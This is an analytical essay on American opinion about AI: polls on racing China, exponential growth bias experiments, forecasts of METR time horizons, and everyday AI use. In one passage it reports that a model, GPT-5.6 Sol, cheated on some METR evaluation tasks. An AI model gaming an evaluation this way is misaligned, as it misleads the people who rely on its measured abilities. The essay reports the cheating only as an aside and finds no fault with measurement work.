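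In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage the risks and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid advances (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording of the question probably explains part of this caution. Few people like to speak against being careful, and the cautious option, as Balara describes it, did not say that the United States might fall behind.

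In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter and looser AI rules if stricter rules might give China the lead. A majority still wanted stricter rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favored them than opposed them. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when the drawback it named was that American companies would become less competitive.

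A Politico poll from September 2026, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), found no such majority. Although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

Support for caution in these polls is highest when the question is vague about the drawbacks and lowest when it combines a deliberate slowdown with the prospect of falling behind. The wording may not have caused the difference, because the polls come from four organizations over more than a year, and some cover all adults while others cover only registered voters. Politico also asked about a deliberate slowdown, a bigger step than tighter safety rules, which a government can adopt without slowing AI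 much.

Two questions in a 2025 Gallup survey provide better evidence that mentioning a rival changes people's answers. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% were in favor and 48% against. When it asked whether the country should do so if other countries developed them first, 53% were in favor and 32% against. Falling behind an enemy's arsenal is an obvious danger, so the effect may be smaller for questions about chatbots or office software.

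Forced choices also require respondents to accept a disputed premise, that safety rules would weaken America's lead in AI. Someone who believes the rules would do the United States no harm, or would even help its companies by making their products more trustworthy, can't say so. If she picks the rules, the pollster counts her as willing to give up the lead. The result shows which goal people rank higher if the two conflict, but it doesn't show that they care little about the other. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, most voters supported both keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

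A choice between racing and falling behind also leaves out agreements with other countries, and support for these too depends on the partners named in the question. Gallup found that 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only its closest allies, and 14% alone. When Fox News (2026) asked in May about coordinating regulation with "other countries", without describing them as friendly, 51% of voters favored coordination and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it.

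### "Too fast"

The AP-NORC poll also asked about the speed of AI development in the United States. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, while most of the rest thought it was about right. In other polls, the share who said "too fast" ranged from half to 71%. The 71% figure is from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

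These answers show that far more Americans would like AI to slow down than speed up, but not how fast they think it is moving. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how AI's pace compared with what people had expected, and 51% said it was moving faster, 38% about as expected and 8% slower. By their own account, about half of Americans had underestimated the speed of AI progress. Memories of old expectations are unreliable, and some people may have had none, but the result agrees with the forecasts of LEAP's public respondents, which were also too low. It also means that many people have noticed their mistake, though they may still underestimate progress over the next few years.

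### Party, age, education and familiarity

The groups that most often think China is ahead are not the ones that care most about beating it. These are Pew's figures for the two sexes and for supporters of the two parties, including people who only lean toward one:

| Group | US ahead | China ahead | US lead extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 7% | 41% | 36% |
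| Republicans | 17% | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats | 9% | 43% | 34% |

Democrats and women are the least keen on the race, although they would be the keenest if fear of losing drove support. Both answers may partly reflect general attitudes to the country, the current president and AI. Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a Democrat who dislikes his record on technology may be more willing to believe that China is winning and less willing to support his goal. However, Pew's figures are for groups, and within each group the people who think China is ahead could still be the ones who worry most about it.

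Age makes an even bigger difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% consider American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. More than a third of the younger group say it matters little or not at all. RAND also found that older people tend to attach more importance to leading. The older group grew up during the Cold War, which may have taught them to see technology as a contest between great powers, but neither survey tested this. Young adults are also more worried than people over 60 about the pace of AI, according to the AP's account of its poll.

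Graduates value leadership more than other Americans do, by 50% to 39% in Pew's survey. RAND's respondents with no education beyond high school also rated it lower than other respondents did.

To see how the answers varied with familiarity, RAND asked people to rate how well they knew AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. It adjusted the results for sex, age and education. People who considered themselves more familiar with AI thought it more important for the United States to lead. They were hardly more concerned about a Chinese lead, because concern was already high among people who knew little about AI. RAND interprets this to mean that Americans value leadership in AI for the opportunities the technology offers, but fear a Chinese lead because of how they view China in general.

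This is plausible, but familiarity may not be the cause. People who are enthusiastic about AI are likely both to try more of it and to want their country to excel at it. RAND did not adjust for party, and the parties differed by 20 points on Pew's question about importance. RAND also relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and confident people may give higher numbers to everything. However, the answers about China weaken that last explanation, because they should have risen by as much and did not.

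Pew's data on chatbot users offer a partial check, since chatbot use is a more concrete measure than feeling familiar with AI. Users were ten points less likely than non-users to be unsure who was ahead. They more often named the United States or called the contest even, but 36% of both groups named China. Using AI seems to go with having an opinion and a slightly better chance of being right, but it does little to dispel the belief that China leads. If RAND is right about where the fear of China comes from, teaching people more about AI would not do much to change that fear either.

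### How much voters care

Almost anyone will give a pollster an opinion on China and AI, but few Americans appear to have based their vote on the issue in 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll that asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about. AI ranked last of 13, though half of the same voters said it was moving too fast. The low ranking is more believable because the poll's sponsor had good reason to welcome a higher one. The sponsor was a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against when he ran for Congress.

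Public First's international survey appears to show the opposite. According to GZERO Media (2026), slightly more than one person in three counted the development of AI as a leading worry for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. But that figure combines 15 countries, and a concern about the next five years need not affect a vote this autumn. The fears people mentioned most were losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by criminals. The survey listed geopolitical rivalry separately, so even people who consider AI a major concern may not be worried mainly about the contest with China.

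Neither American party had a clear lead in public trust on AI before the November midterm elections. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Later that month, an AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither.

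A list of issues can also hide some of AI's influence on votes. The AP noted that data centers were prominent in several of the year's major races. In the Annenberg survey, 38% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, and only 14% expected a positive one. A voter angry about a nearby data center's effect on her electricity bill may well tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living. She would be voting partly on AI, though not on who leads the race with China or how fast the models are improving.

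## Experiments on how people judge accelerating growth

LEAP's public respondents roughly knew what AI could do in spring 2026 but expected it to improve very slowly after the end of that year. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each period. Half a century of experiments shows that the bias is common and often large. It may explain part of the public's forecast, but both the public and the experts predicted slower improvement than even a straight-line projection would give.

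### The bias and its usual model

If a quantity starts at *k* and grows by a fraction *r* in each period, then after *t* periods it is

*k*(1 + *r*)^*t*

In the usual model of the bias, a person believes that it will be

*a* · *k*(1 + *r*)^(*bt*)

where *a* is about 1 and *b* is less than 1. Someone with a *b* of one half still expects growth to compound, but as though only half the time had passed. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and doubles every year. After six years it is 6,400, but she expects 800, an eighth of the right answer. After twelve years it is 409,600 and she expects 6,400, which is one sixty-fourth. The further ahead she looks, the worse her forecast gets.

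In the classic experiment, published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series, such as a rising index of pollution, by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) give a typical yearly series in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*: 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so it reaches 22,026 five years after the last number shown. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, the exponent in people's forecasts in the 1975 experiment was typically less than 0.2 times the correct one, a ratio called *b*. With a *b* of 0.2, a person starting from 148 would forecast about 400, less than 2% of the right answer.

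In the 1978 paper, showing people more of the series did not help. But Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell, as in 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403.

The 1975 experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists increasingly cited it to argue that people cannot understand exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argued that its design was flawed and that the researchers had shown the same bias they were studying, but still thinks their conclusion was right. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, had earlier objected to the model because a polynomial curve fitted another researcher's inflation data better. The value of *b* therefore summarizes people's answers but may not describe how they think.

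Later experiments with other designs support the main finding. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) showed 122 people 20 graphs each during the pandemic. Most estimates were again far too low. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value and exponential growth looks like a straight line, the estimates were close to correct.

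In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) ran an experiment with financial incentives and found that participants also greatly overestimated the accuracy of their answers. A calculator can fix the arithmetic, but not a misunderstanding of what kind of growth is involved.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The size of the error depends heavily on how the growth is described. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this on March 25 and 26, 2020, with 227 students at Swiss universities, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering. The most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture. The students imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. A random half were given the daily growth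 rate, and the others were given the doubling time.

The growth itself was the same for both groups, apart from rounding. Schonger and Sele's follow-up, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), gives these medians:

| Students' task | Correct answer | Median with growth rate | Median with doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
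| Cases after fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by cutting fast growth to slow | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth was fast, 90% of the students who read a growth rate gave answers that were too low, compared with 67% of those who read a doubling time. If *a* is 1, the median answers imply that *b* is about 0.4 for growth rates and 0.8 for doubling times. Both values of *b* are far above those from 1975, so *b* is not a fixed property of the human mind.

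The students seem to have recognized the bias in others more easily than in themselves. Most underestimated fast growth, but at the end of the study more than four in five thought that most of the others had underestimated it.

Participants did worst on the last question in the table, where most gave a number even smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. For AI, this suggests that people who underestimate fast growth may underestimate even more how much difference slowing it down would make. METR already reports its results as doubling times, the form people handle better.

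### When people correct the error

Correcting the bias can also change what people want a government to do. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies in the second half of March 2020 for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They recruited Americans through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and let nobody take part twice.

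In Study 1, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives gave higher numbers than liberals for the early days but underestimated the growth more. Like LEAP's public, participants underestimated the speed of change but not the starting point.

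In Study 2, a random half of the participants first read a warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates for the past week were more accurate than the other half's, and they were more in favor of social distancing. But only they were given the doubling time, which may explain the result without any improvement in how they reasoned about growth.

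Study 3 removed this problem by telling all participants the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Half of them then estimated the number 15 days ahead directly. The other half first wrote down four estimates in between, three days apart, which made it easy to double each time. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

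Chance alone would produce differences in support this large about one time in 50 in Study 2 (*p* = 0.019) and one time in 40 in Study 3 (*p* = 0.024). This is decent evidence of an effect, but not of a large one, because the article doesn't report how much support rose. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had mostly failed. They think theirs worked because the virus was in the news every day and threatened participants personally.

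The same exercise might well raise people's forecasts for AI, but its effect on their political views is harder to predict. In March 2020, faster spread of COVID-19 was a reason for distancing. Someone who learns that AI is improving faster than she thought may want to slow it down, or may want her country to develop advanced AI before China does. Experiments with messages about AI, covered in a later section, are a better guide to these political effects.

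### The public's forecast for AI

LEAP's Wave 8 allows a rough check for the bias because it included two forecasts of the same measure. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's median forecast was 3 hours by the end of the year, which is one doubling in about 8.4 months. Their median forecast for when the horizon would reach 8 hours, another 1.4 doublings, was 2037. If it kept doubling every 8.4 months, it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. If it instead grew linearly, by 1.5 hours every 8.4 months, it would reach 8 hours in spring 2029.

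The same calculation for all three groups gives:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if doubling continues | 8 hours on a straight line | Group's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

The public's two answers imply that the horizon would grow by about half an hour a year after 2026, even though it had just grown by an hour and a half in eight months. In the model, this corresponds to a *b* of about 0.09. Exponential growth bias rarely makes people underestimate growth this much. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, treating 26% daily growth as linear gives about 8,600 cases, and even the students who did worst had a median estimate of 15,000. Only the 1975 results come close to the public's forecast.

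The experts' median forecast was also more than a year later than a straight-line extrapolation would give. Lammers and colleagues review studies in which the bias also affects people with mathematical training. But many of LEAP's experts work with exponential curves for a living, so they are unlikely to have simply forgotten that growth compounds. Something else probably pushed their forecasts later, and it may have done the same to the public's.

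The public may expect AI's growth to level off. Rapid growth in everyday life usually does, as with children's height or sales of a new gadget, so it is sensible to expect the same of an unfamiliar trend. However, AI's growth would have to slow abruptly at the end of 2026 to match the public's answers.

The survey's format may also matter. LEAP asked for the 2026 horizon and the eight-hour date in separate questions, so a respondent could answer each without thinking of the other. The medians can also come from different people, so perhaps nobody held this exact pair of beliefs. The second question was about software tasks that take an expert "8 hours or more". Read literally, that includes tasks that take months, which is a much harder test than an 80% horizon of eight hours.

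Few people are used to thinking in terms of hours of expert effort at 80% reliability, either. Eight hours is also a working day, so some respondents may have estimated when AI will do a programmer's whole job, which they put about ten years away, rather than when it will reach eight hours on METR's measure.

No published experiment appears to have directly measured exponential growth bias for AI, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could show everyone the same past AI time horizons, tell a random half how long the horizon takes to double, and ask everyone to forecast it for each year up to 2030. If the half who were told gave much higher numbers, trouble with compounding would partly explain the other half's lower forecasts. Researchers would also have to ask whether people expected progress to slow down, because someone who understands exponential growth may still give low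 forecasts if they expect a plateau.

### Is AI progress exponential?

A low forecast underestimates exponential growth only if the growth is exponential. METR fits an exponential trend to its time horizons because an exponential matched its 2025 data much better than a straight line did. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fits the data at least as well. A sigmoid looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off toward a ceiling. They fitted one to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated that the inflection point was June 6, 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

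Later measurements make it possible to test this curve. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for the models on either side of the inflection date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The ceiling should therefore be between about three and four and a half hours.

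AI models passed the ceiling almost at once. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, but the fit did not include it. Opus 4.6 followed at about twelve hours, with a wide 95% interval whose lower bound, 5.3 hours, is also above the ceiling. METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, still more than twice the ceiling. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, and counting cheating as success gave more than 270.

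Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, which has held up better. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for "reasoning", the training that has taught models since late 2024 to work through a problem before answering. As one curve flattens, the other rises, so their product looks exponential for a while. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

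Neither sigmoid can more than double after its inflection point, so the horizon could grow at most fourfold after June 2026. If METR's older trend of doubling every seven months is continued from GPT-5, the horizon that month is about six hours, so the limit is around 25 hours. In November, Faisal reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, for the newest models. Newsroom America also describes METR's November results as a continued exponential trend for some abilities. This is evidence against the two-part model, but it doesn't rule it out. METR mostly estimated how long its longest tasks take people, and if those estimates are double the true times, the newest models are still under the limit.

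Ge and colleagues say that both their curves and continued exponential growth are plausible. They tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. METR objects to fitting sigmoids because the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. For the same reason, the measurements so far can't show that growth will continue.

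Some forecasts have been too fast. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply, implied a horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The preview of Mythos reached only 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. That was still nearly three doublings in nine months, and the measure LEAP asked about showed no sign of a plateau.

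A person can also compound correctly and still forecast too little growth. Cotra, for example, forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year gave somewhat under 20 hours, and she went higher in case growth had become faster, but it had sped up by more than she allowed for. Exponential growth bias can't explain an error like this, and teaching people about compounding would not prevent it.

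Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling AI progress exponential requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. No such scale exists for AI, so the shape of the curve depends on what is measured. On METR's tasks, the easy stretch that Fithian found ends at tasks that take people about half an hour, and above that, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. The leading models passed half an hour by early 2025, so the easy stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then. In any case, LEAP asked for a number of hours, and a forecast of hours can be too low whether or not hours are a good measure of ability.

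AI may progress at a different rate on ordinary work. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the time horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than projections from METR's chart. The data cover only one company for four months, and companies may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Still, any LEAP respondent who was thinking of everyday office work had better grounds for expecting slow growth than METR's chart suggests.

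## What people see of AI in daily life

Exponential growth bias explains at most part of the public's low forecasts. People may also judge AI by the part of it they encounter, which for most Americans is a chatbot. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, while roughly one in ten named robots or science fiction. By contrast, staff at the leading AI companies use agents that work for hours, sometimes on models the public can't use yet.

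### Use at home and at work

About half of the adults in Pew's survey used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) put weekly use at 65% in May, up from 52% in early 2025. ChatGPT use was almost the same in Rainie and Anderson's survey (43%) as in Pew's (44%), so it doesn't explain the higher figure. But 38% of Rainie and Anderson's respondents used Google's Gemini, compared with only about a quarter of Pew's. Some respondents may have counted the AI summaries above Google's search results as Gemini, which would add many users who have never opened a chatbot.

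Most of this use is light. Ipsos (2026) asked people how heavily they had used AI, and 6% chose "a lot", defined as using it repeatedly or relying on it heavily throughout the day.

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 16% used it a few times a week, and 53% in all used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other industries. About half of employees (49%) said their organization had integrated AI. Gallup treats this as the share of organizations, but the share of businesses is probably lower, because large companies carry more weight in a survey of employees.

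### Inside the leading companies

At OpenAI, by contrast, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). For every eight hours a person in the research organization worked, agents worked about 25 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October the median had reached $2,400 a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month would take ten years to add up to $2,400.

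The growth in spending overstates how much more the agents achieve. Part of it may come from a switch to more expensive models, and OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than these figures have risen. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, but they still failed or needed help on the rest.

Heavy use has also spread beyond programmers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Nearly everyone at the company uses its agent, Codex. Codex use is lower and more uneven outside OpenAI, although the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

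Staff also get new models early. OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra models by July 20. On August 7, it confined Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The public got GPT-6 Astra later. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that researchers' use of agents jumped in late July because they had gained access to Astra.

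AI companies keep some of the evidence private. When METR's staff studied the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. OpenAI currently chooses which figures to release, but it argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the labs, and it wants the law to require companies to publish their progress.

### How someone's picture goes out of date

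Suppose Dana, the Ohio bookkeeper, uses a free chatbot. In *Which AI assistant?*, Vonk (2026) compared five assistants and found that free users mostly get a small, fast model, with limited access to the stronger one. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT* that free users can send it unlimited text messages, so Dana could chat all day and still rarely use the stronger model. Free ChatGPT also takes in only about 12 pages of text, compared with 40 on a paid plan and 250 on the most expensive one. If she gives it a 60-page lease, it may miss most of the terms, and she may conclude that AI can't read leases.

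Most people don't pay for AI. About 3% of households did in February, according to Bank of America data reported by New England Public Media (2026). Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free* gives a figure of 22% of consumers in homes with internet. Parks counted everyone who said they used a paid version, including people whose employers may pay for it, while the bank counted households' own payments.

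People's impression of AI can depend as much on the product they use as on the model behind it. Anthropic found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. A chat user would see an assistant that needs constant direction, while a Claude Code user would see one that can work alone. Anthropic's own staff once copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

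Dana may also stop using chatbots. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of chatbot users had given up on a particular chatbot because of poor or inaccurate answers. In Pew's survey, about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to try one in the next year. If Dana last tried the best available model in April 2025, she used one with a time horizon of just under two hours. By late 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week, roughly 20 times as long. Even if she had kept using chatbots, she might not have noticed the improvement, because a model that gave her a good lasagna recipe in 2025 had little room to improve on it.

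At the office, Dana sees how quickly her employer adopts AI, but AI itself may be improving much faster. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 10% of employees used AI daily in August 2025, and in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 13% did in February 2026. The share was 16% in August 2026, so it rose three percentage points every six months. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the longest time horizon grew nearly fivefold even on METR's strictest count. Someone who judged AI's progress by how many colleagues used it would expect steady growth even if they made no mistake about compounding.

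Unreleased models would add less to Dana's error than the twentyfold gap left by an abandoned chatbot. If a company's internal models are three months ahead, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best public model has a bit more than half the horizon of the internal one. Outsiders probably lose more by not seeing the evidence of how fast research is speeding up, since that evidence helps predict the next few years and they can't get it from a public chatbot.

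### What heavier users believe

Free chatbots don't seem to have left most Americans with a low opinion of AI's present abilities. For Anthropic's first Public Record survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Of 14 kinds of work, respondents rated AI highest on research, where 75% thought it at least as good as people, and lowest on service and support, where 44% did. Anthropic's staff and the American public also nearly agree about what AI can do today. If people judged AI by what they encounter, the staff should rate its abilities higher, because few people see more of it than they do.

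Among people who use AI regularly, more experience is associated with higher ratings of what AI can do. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those who more often handed over whole tasks thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have come to this view by delegating, or delegated because they already held it.

Their expectations of progress varied much less. People in occupations where Claude already does much of the work expected about the same increase over the next year as people in occupations where it does little. This counts against the explanation, because the public and AI company staff disagree mainly about future progress. But the survey left out people who never use Claude and those with fewer than five recent sessions, so it can't show how first using a strong model would affect someone's forecasts.

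People who use AI more also worry about it less. In the Public Record survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses from AI, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. The gap was just as wide (46% and 62%) for the fear that people will become unable to think for themselves.

These differences don't show that using AI makes people worry less. Someone who fears AI may avoid it, and someone who enjoys new technology may use it more and worry less. Nearly two-thirds of the people who used AI daily both at work and at home described themselves as early adopters, compared with 30% of the general public. Anthropic thinks this probably explains why these daily users worried less. The question on job losses also compares people who have jobs with a group that includes retired people and others who don't.

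Education is unlikely to explain the gap between users and non-users. The heaviest users are more often college graduates, but people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than those with at most a high school education. If users and non-users had the same education, the gap might be even wider.

The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in its analysis of workers, arguing that familiarity with AI makes the risk more personal. Both findings could be true, because fearing that AI will take jobs in general is different from fearing for one's own. Only 10% of the Claude users in Anthropic's other survey thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, and on average they worried more about other people's jobs.

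### An experiment with ChatGPT

To separate cause from correlation, researchers have to decide who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated document. To make people try harder, the researchers paid the best tenth of each group a bonus.

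Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see benefits in AI and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. People often feel that something is less dangerous when they find it useful. Using ChatGPT did not make them think they were more likely to lose their own jobs in the next five years, whether to a machine or to someone better with technology. But they became more supportive of government help for workers, perhaps because they expected AI to harm others.

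Some subgroups differed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Among people without a degree, 14% of those with ChatGPT feared losing their jobs to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of those without it. Among graduates, the shares were 8% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers compared many subgroups, so the increase among non-graduates could also be due to chance. Because only about one person in ten was worried, an experiment of this size could also miss a change of two or three points in the whole sample.

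The results show that using AI can make people view it more favorably, so use may explain part of the difference between users and non-users in American surveys. They provide little evidence on whether using AI changes how fast people expect it to improve, because the researchers didn't ask. The participants also used a 2023 chatbot for less than half an hour, and all of them already had accounts, although 23% said they never used theirs. An agent that finishes a day's bookkeeping while Dana is at lunch might affect her differently. The study, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025), warns that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

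### When little seems to change

Dana may also be right about what she sees. If her office works much as it did two years ago, that is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed bookkeeping in Ohio. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds the benefits mostly in individual tasks, with less change in wider workplace systems. The leading models fail to meet Epoch's standard for an employee, which suggests that ignorance and timid managers are not the only reasons for slow adoption.

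Something similar may be true of the dangers. OpenAI's worry about Astra's hacking abilities dates from August. Yet Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists polls from June and September that showed no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss small increases and attacks on companies, but they suggest that people who had noticed nothing new were not overlooking a wave of attacks on ordinary people.

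This supports people's judgement of AI's consequences so far. But an unchanged office doesn't show that AI isn't improving, since companies can take years to reorganize around a tool that already works. Slow adoption so far also doesn't mean that adoption will stay slow. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that businesses sent three times as many requests to its large reasoning models in December 2026 as seven months earlier.

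### News

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, but 96% know at least a little about AI. The share who have heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Much of what non-users believe must therefore come from the news, social media and other people. This matters particularly for the contest with China, since using a chatbot would teach people little about China. Americans aged 65 and over attach the most importance to leading in AI, yet roughly three-quarters of them never use a chatbot.

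Gebru and Bender accuse journalists of repeating AI companies' exaggerations, but a cautious headline can also mislead by hiding how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's November figures showed that agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, and that success varied widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes put the variation in its headline and the doubling further down, so a reader who saw only the headline would have learned, correctly, that AI is uneven, but not how fast it was improving.

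A single headline can't show how the news typically covers AI, so researchers would need a content analysis of a large sample of stories. They could record, for example, how many stories compare a new result with an earlier one and how many only announce it. If few made the comparison, someone could read about every new model and still not know how fast AI is improving. To show that coverage changes beliefs, researchers would also need an experiment, because people who already find AI impressive may choose to read more about it.

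Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes an experiment on a closely related question, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. The experiment tests how people weigh expert forecasts, which most would normally see in the news, against their own encounters with AI when they form views on social policy.

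## Prosperity and the perception of danger

Someone who follows the news and understands compounding might still pay little attention to the contest over AI because her life is comfortable. Some writers argue that people in rich, peaceful countries get used to safety and notice threats from rival powers later than they should. Psychologists and economists have studied four mechanisms that could have this effect, but mostly for personal or financial risks, and three of the four don't depend on wealth.

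### Lippmann's column

In October 1957, a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the columnist Walter Lippmann wrote that "with prosperity acting as a narcotic", American public life had become "increasingly doped and without purpose". He also blamed philistinism and McCarthyism, the hunt for supposed communists. The Los Angeles Times' *Space* (2007) quotes the column.

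Lippmann was complaining about Americans' goals more than their ability to see a threat. In another line, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beep . . . Beep . . . Beep*, he attacked the "enormous fallacy" that the country's highest purpose was to let people enjoy more consumer goods. A country that believed this might see a danger clearly and still do little about it.

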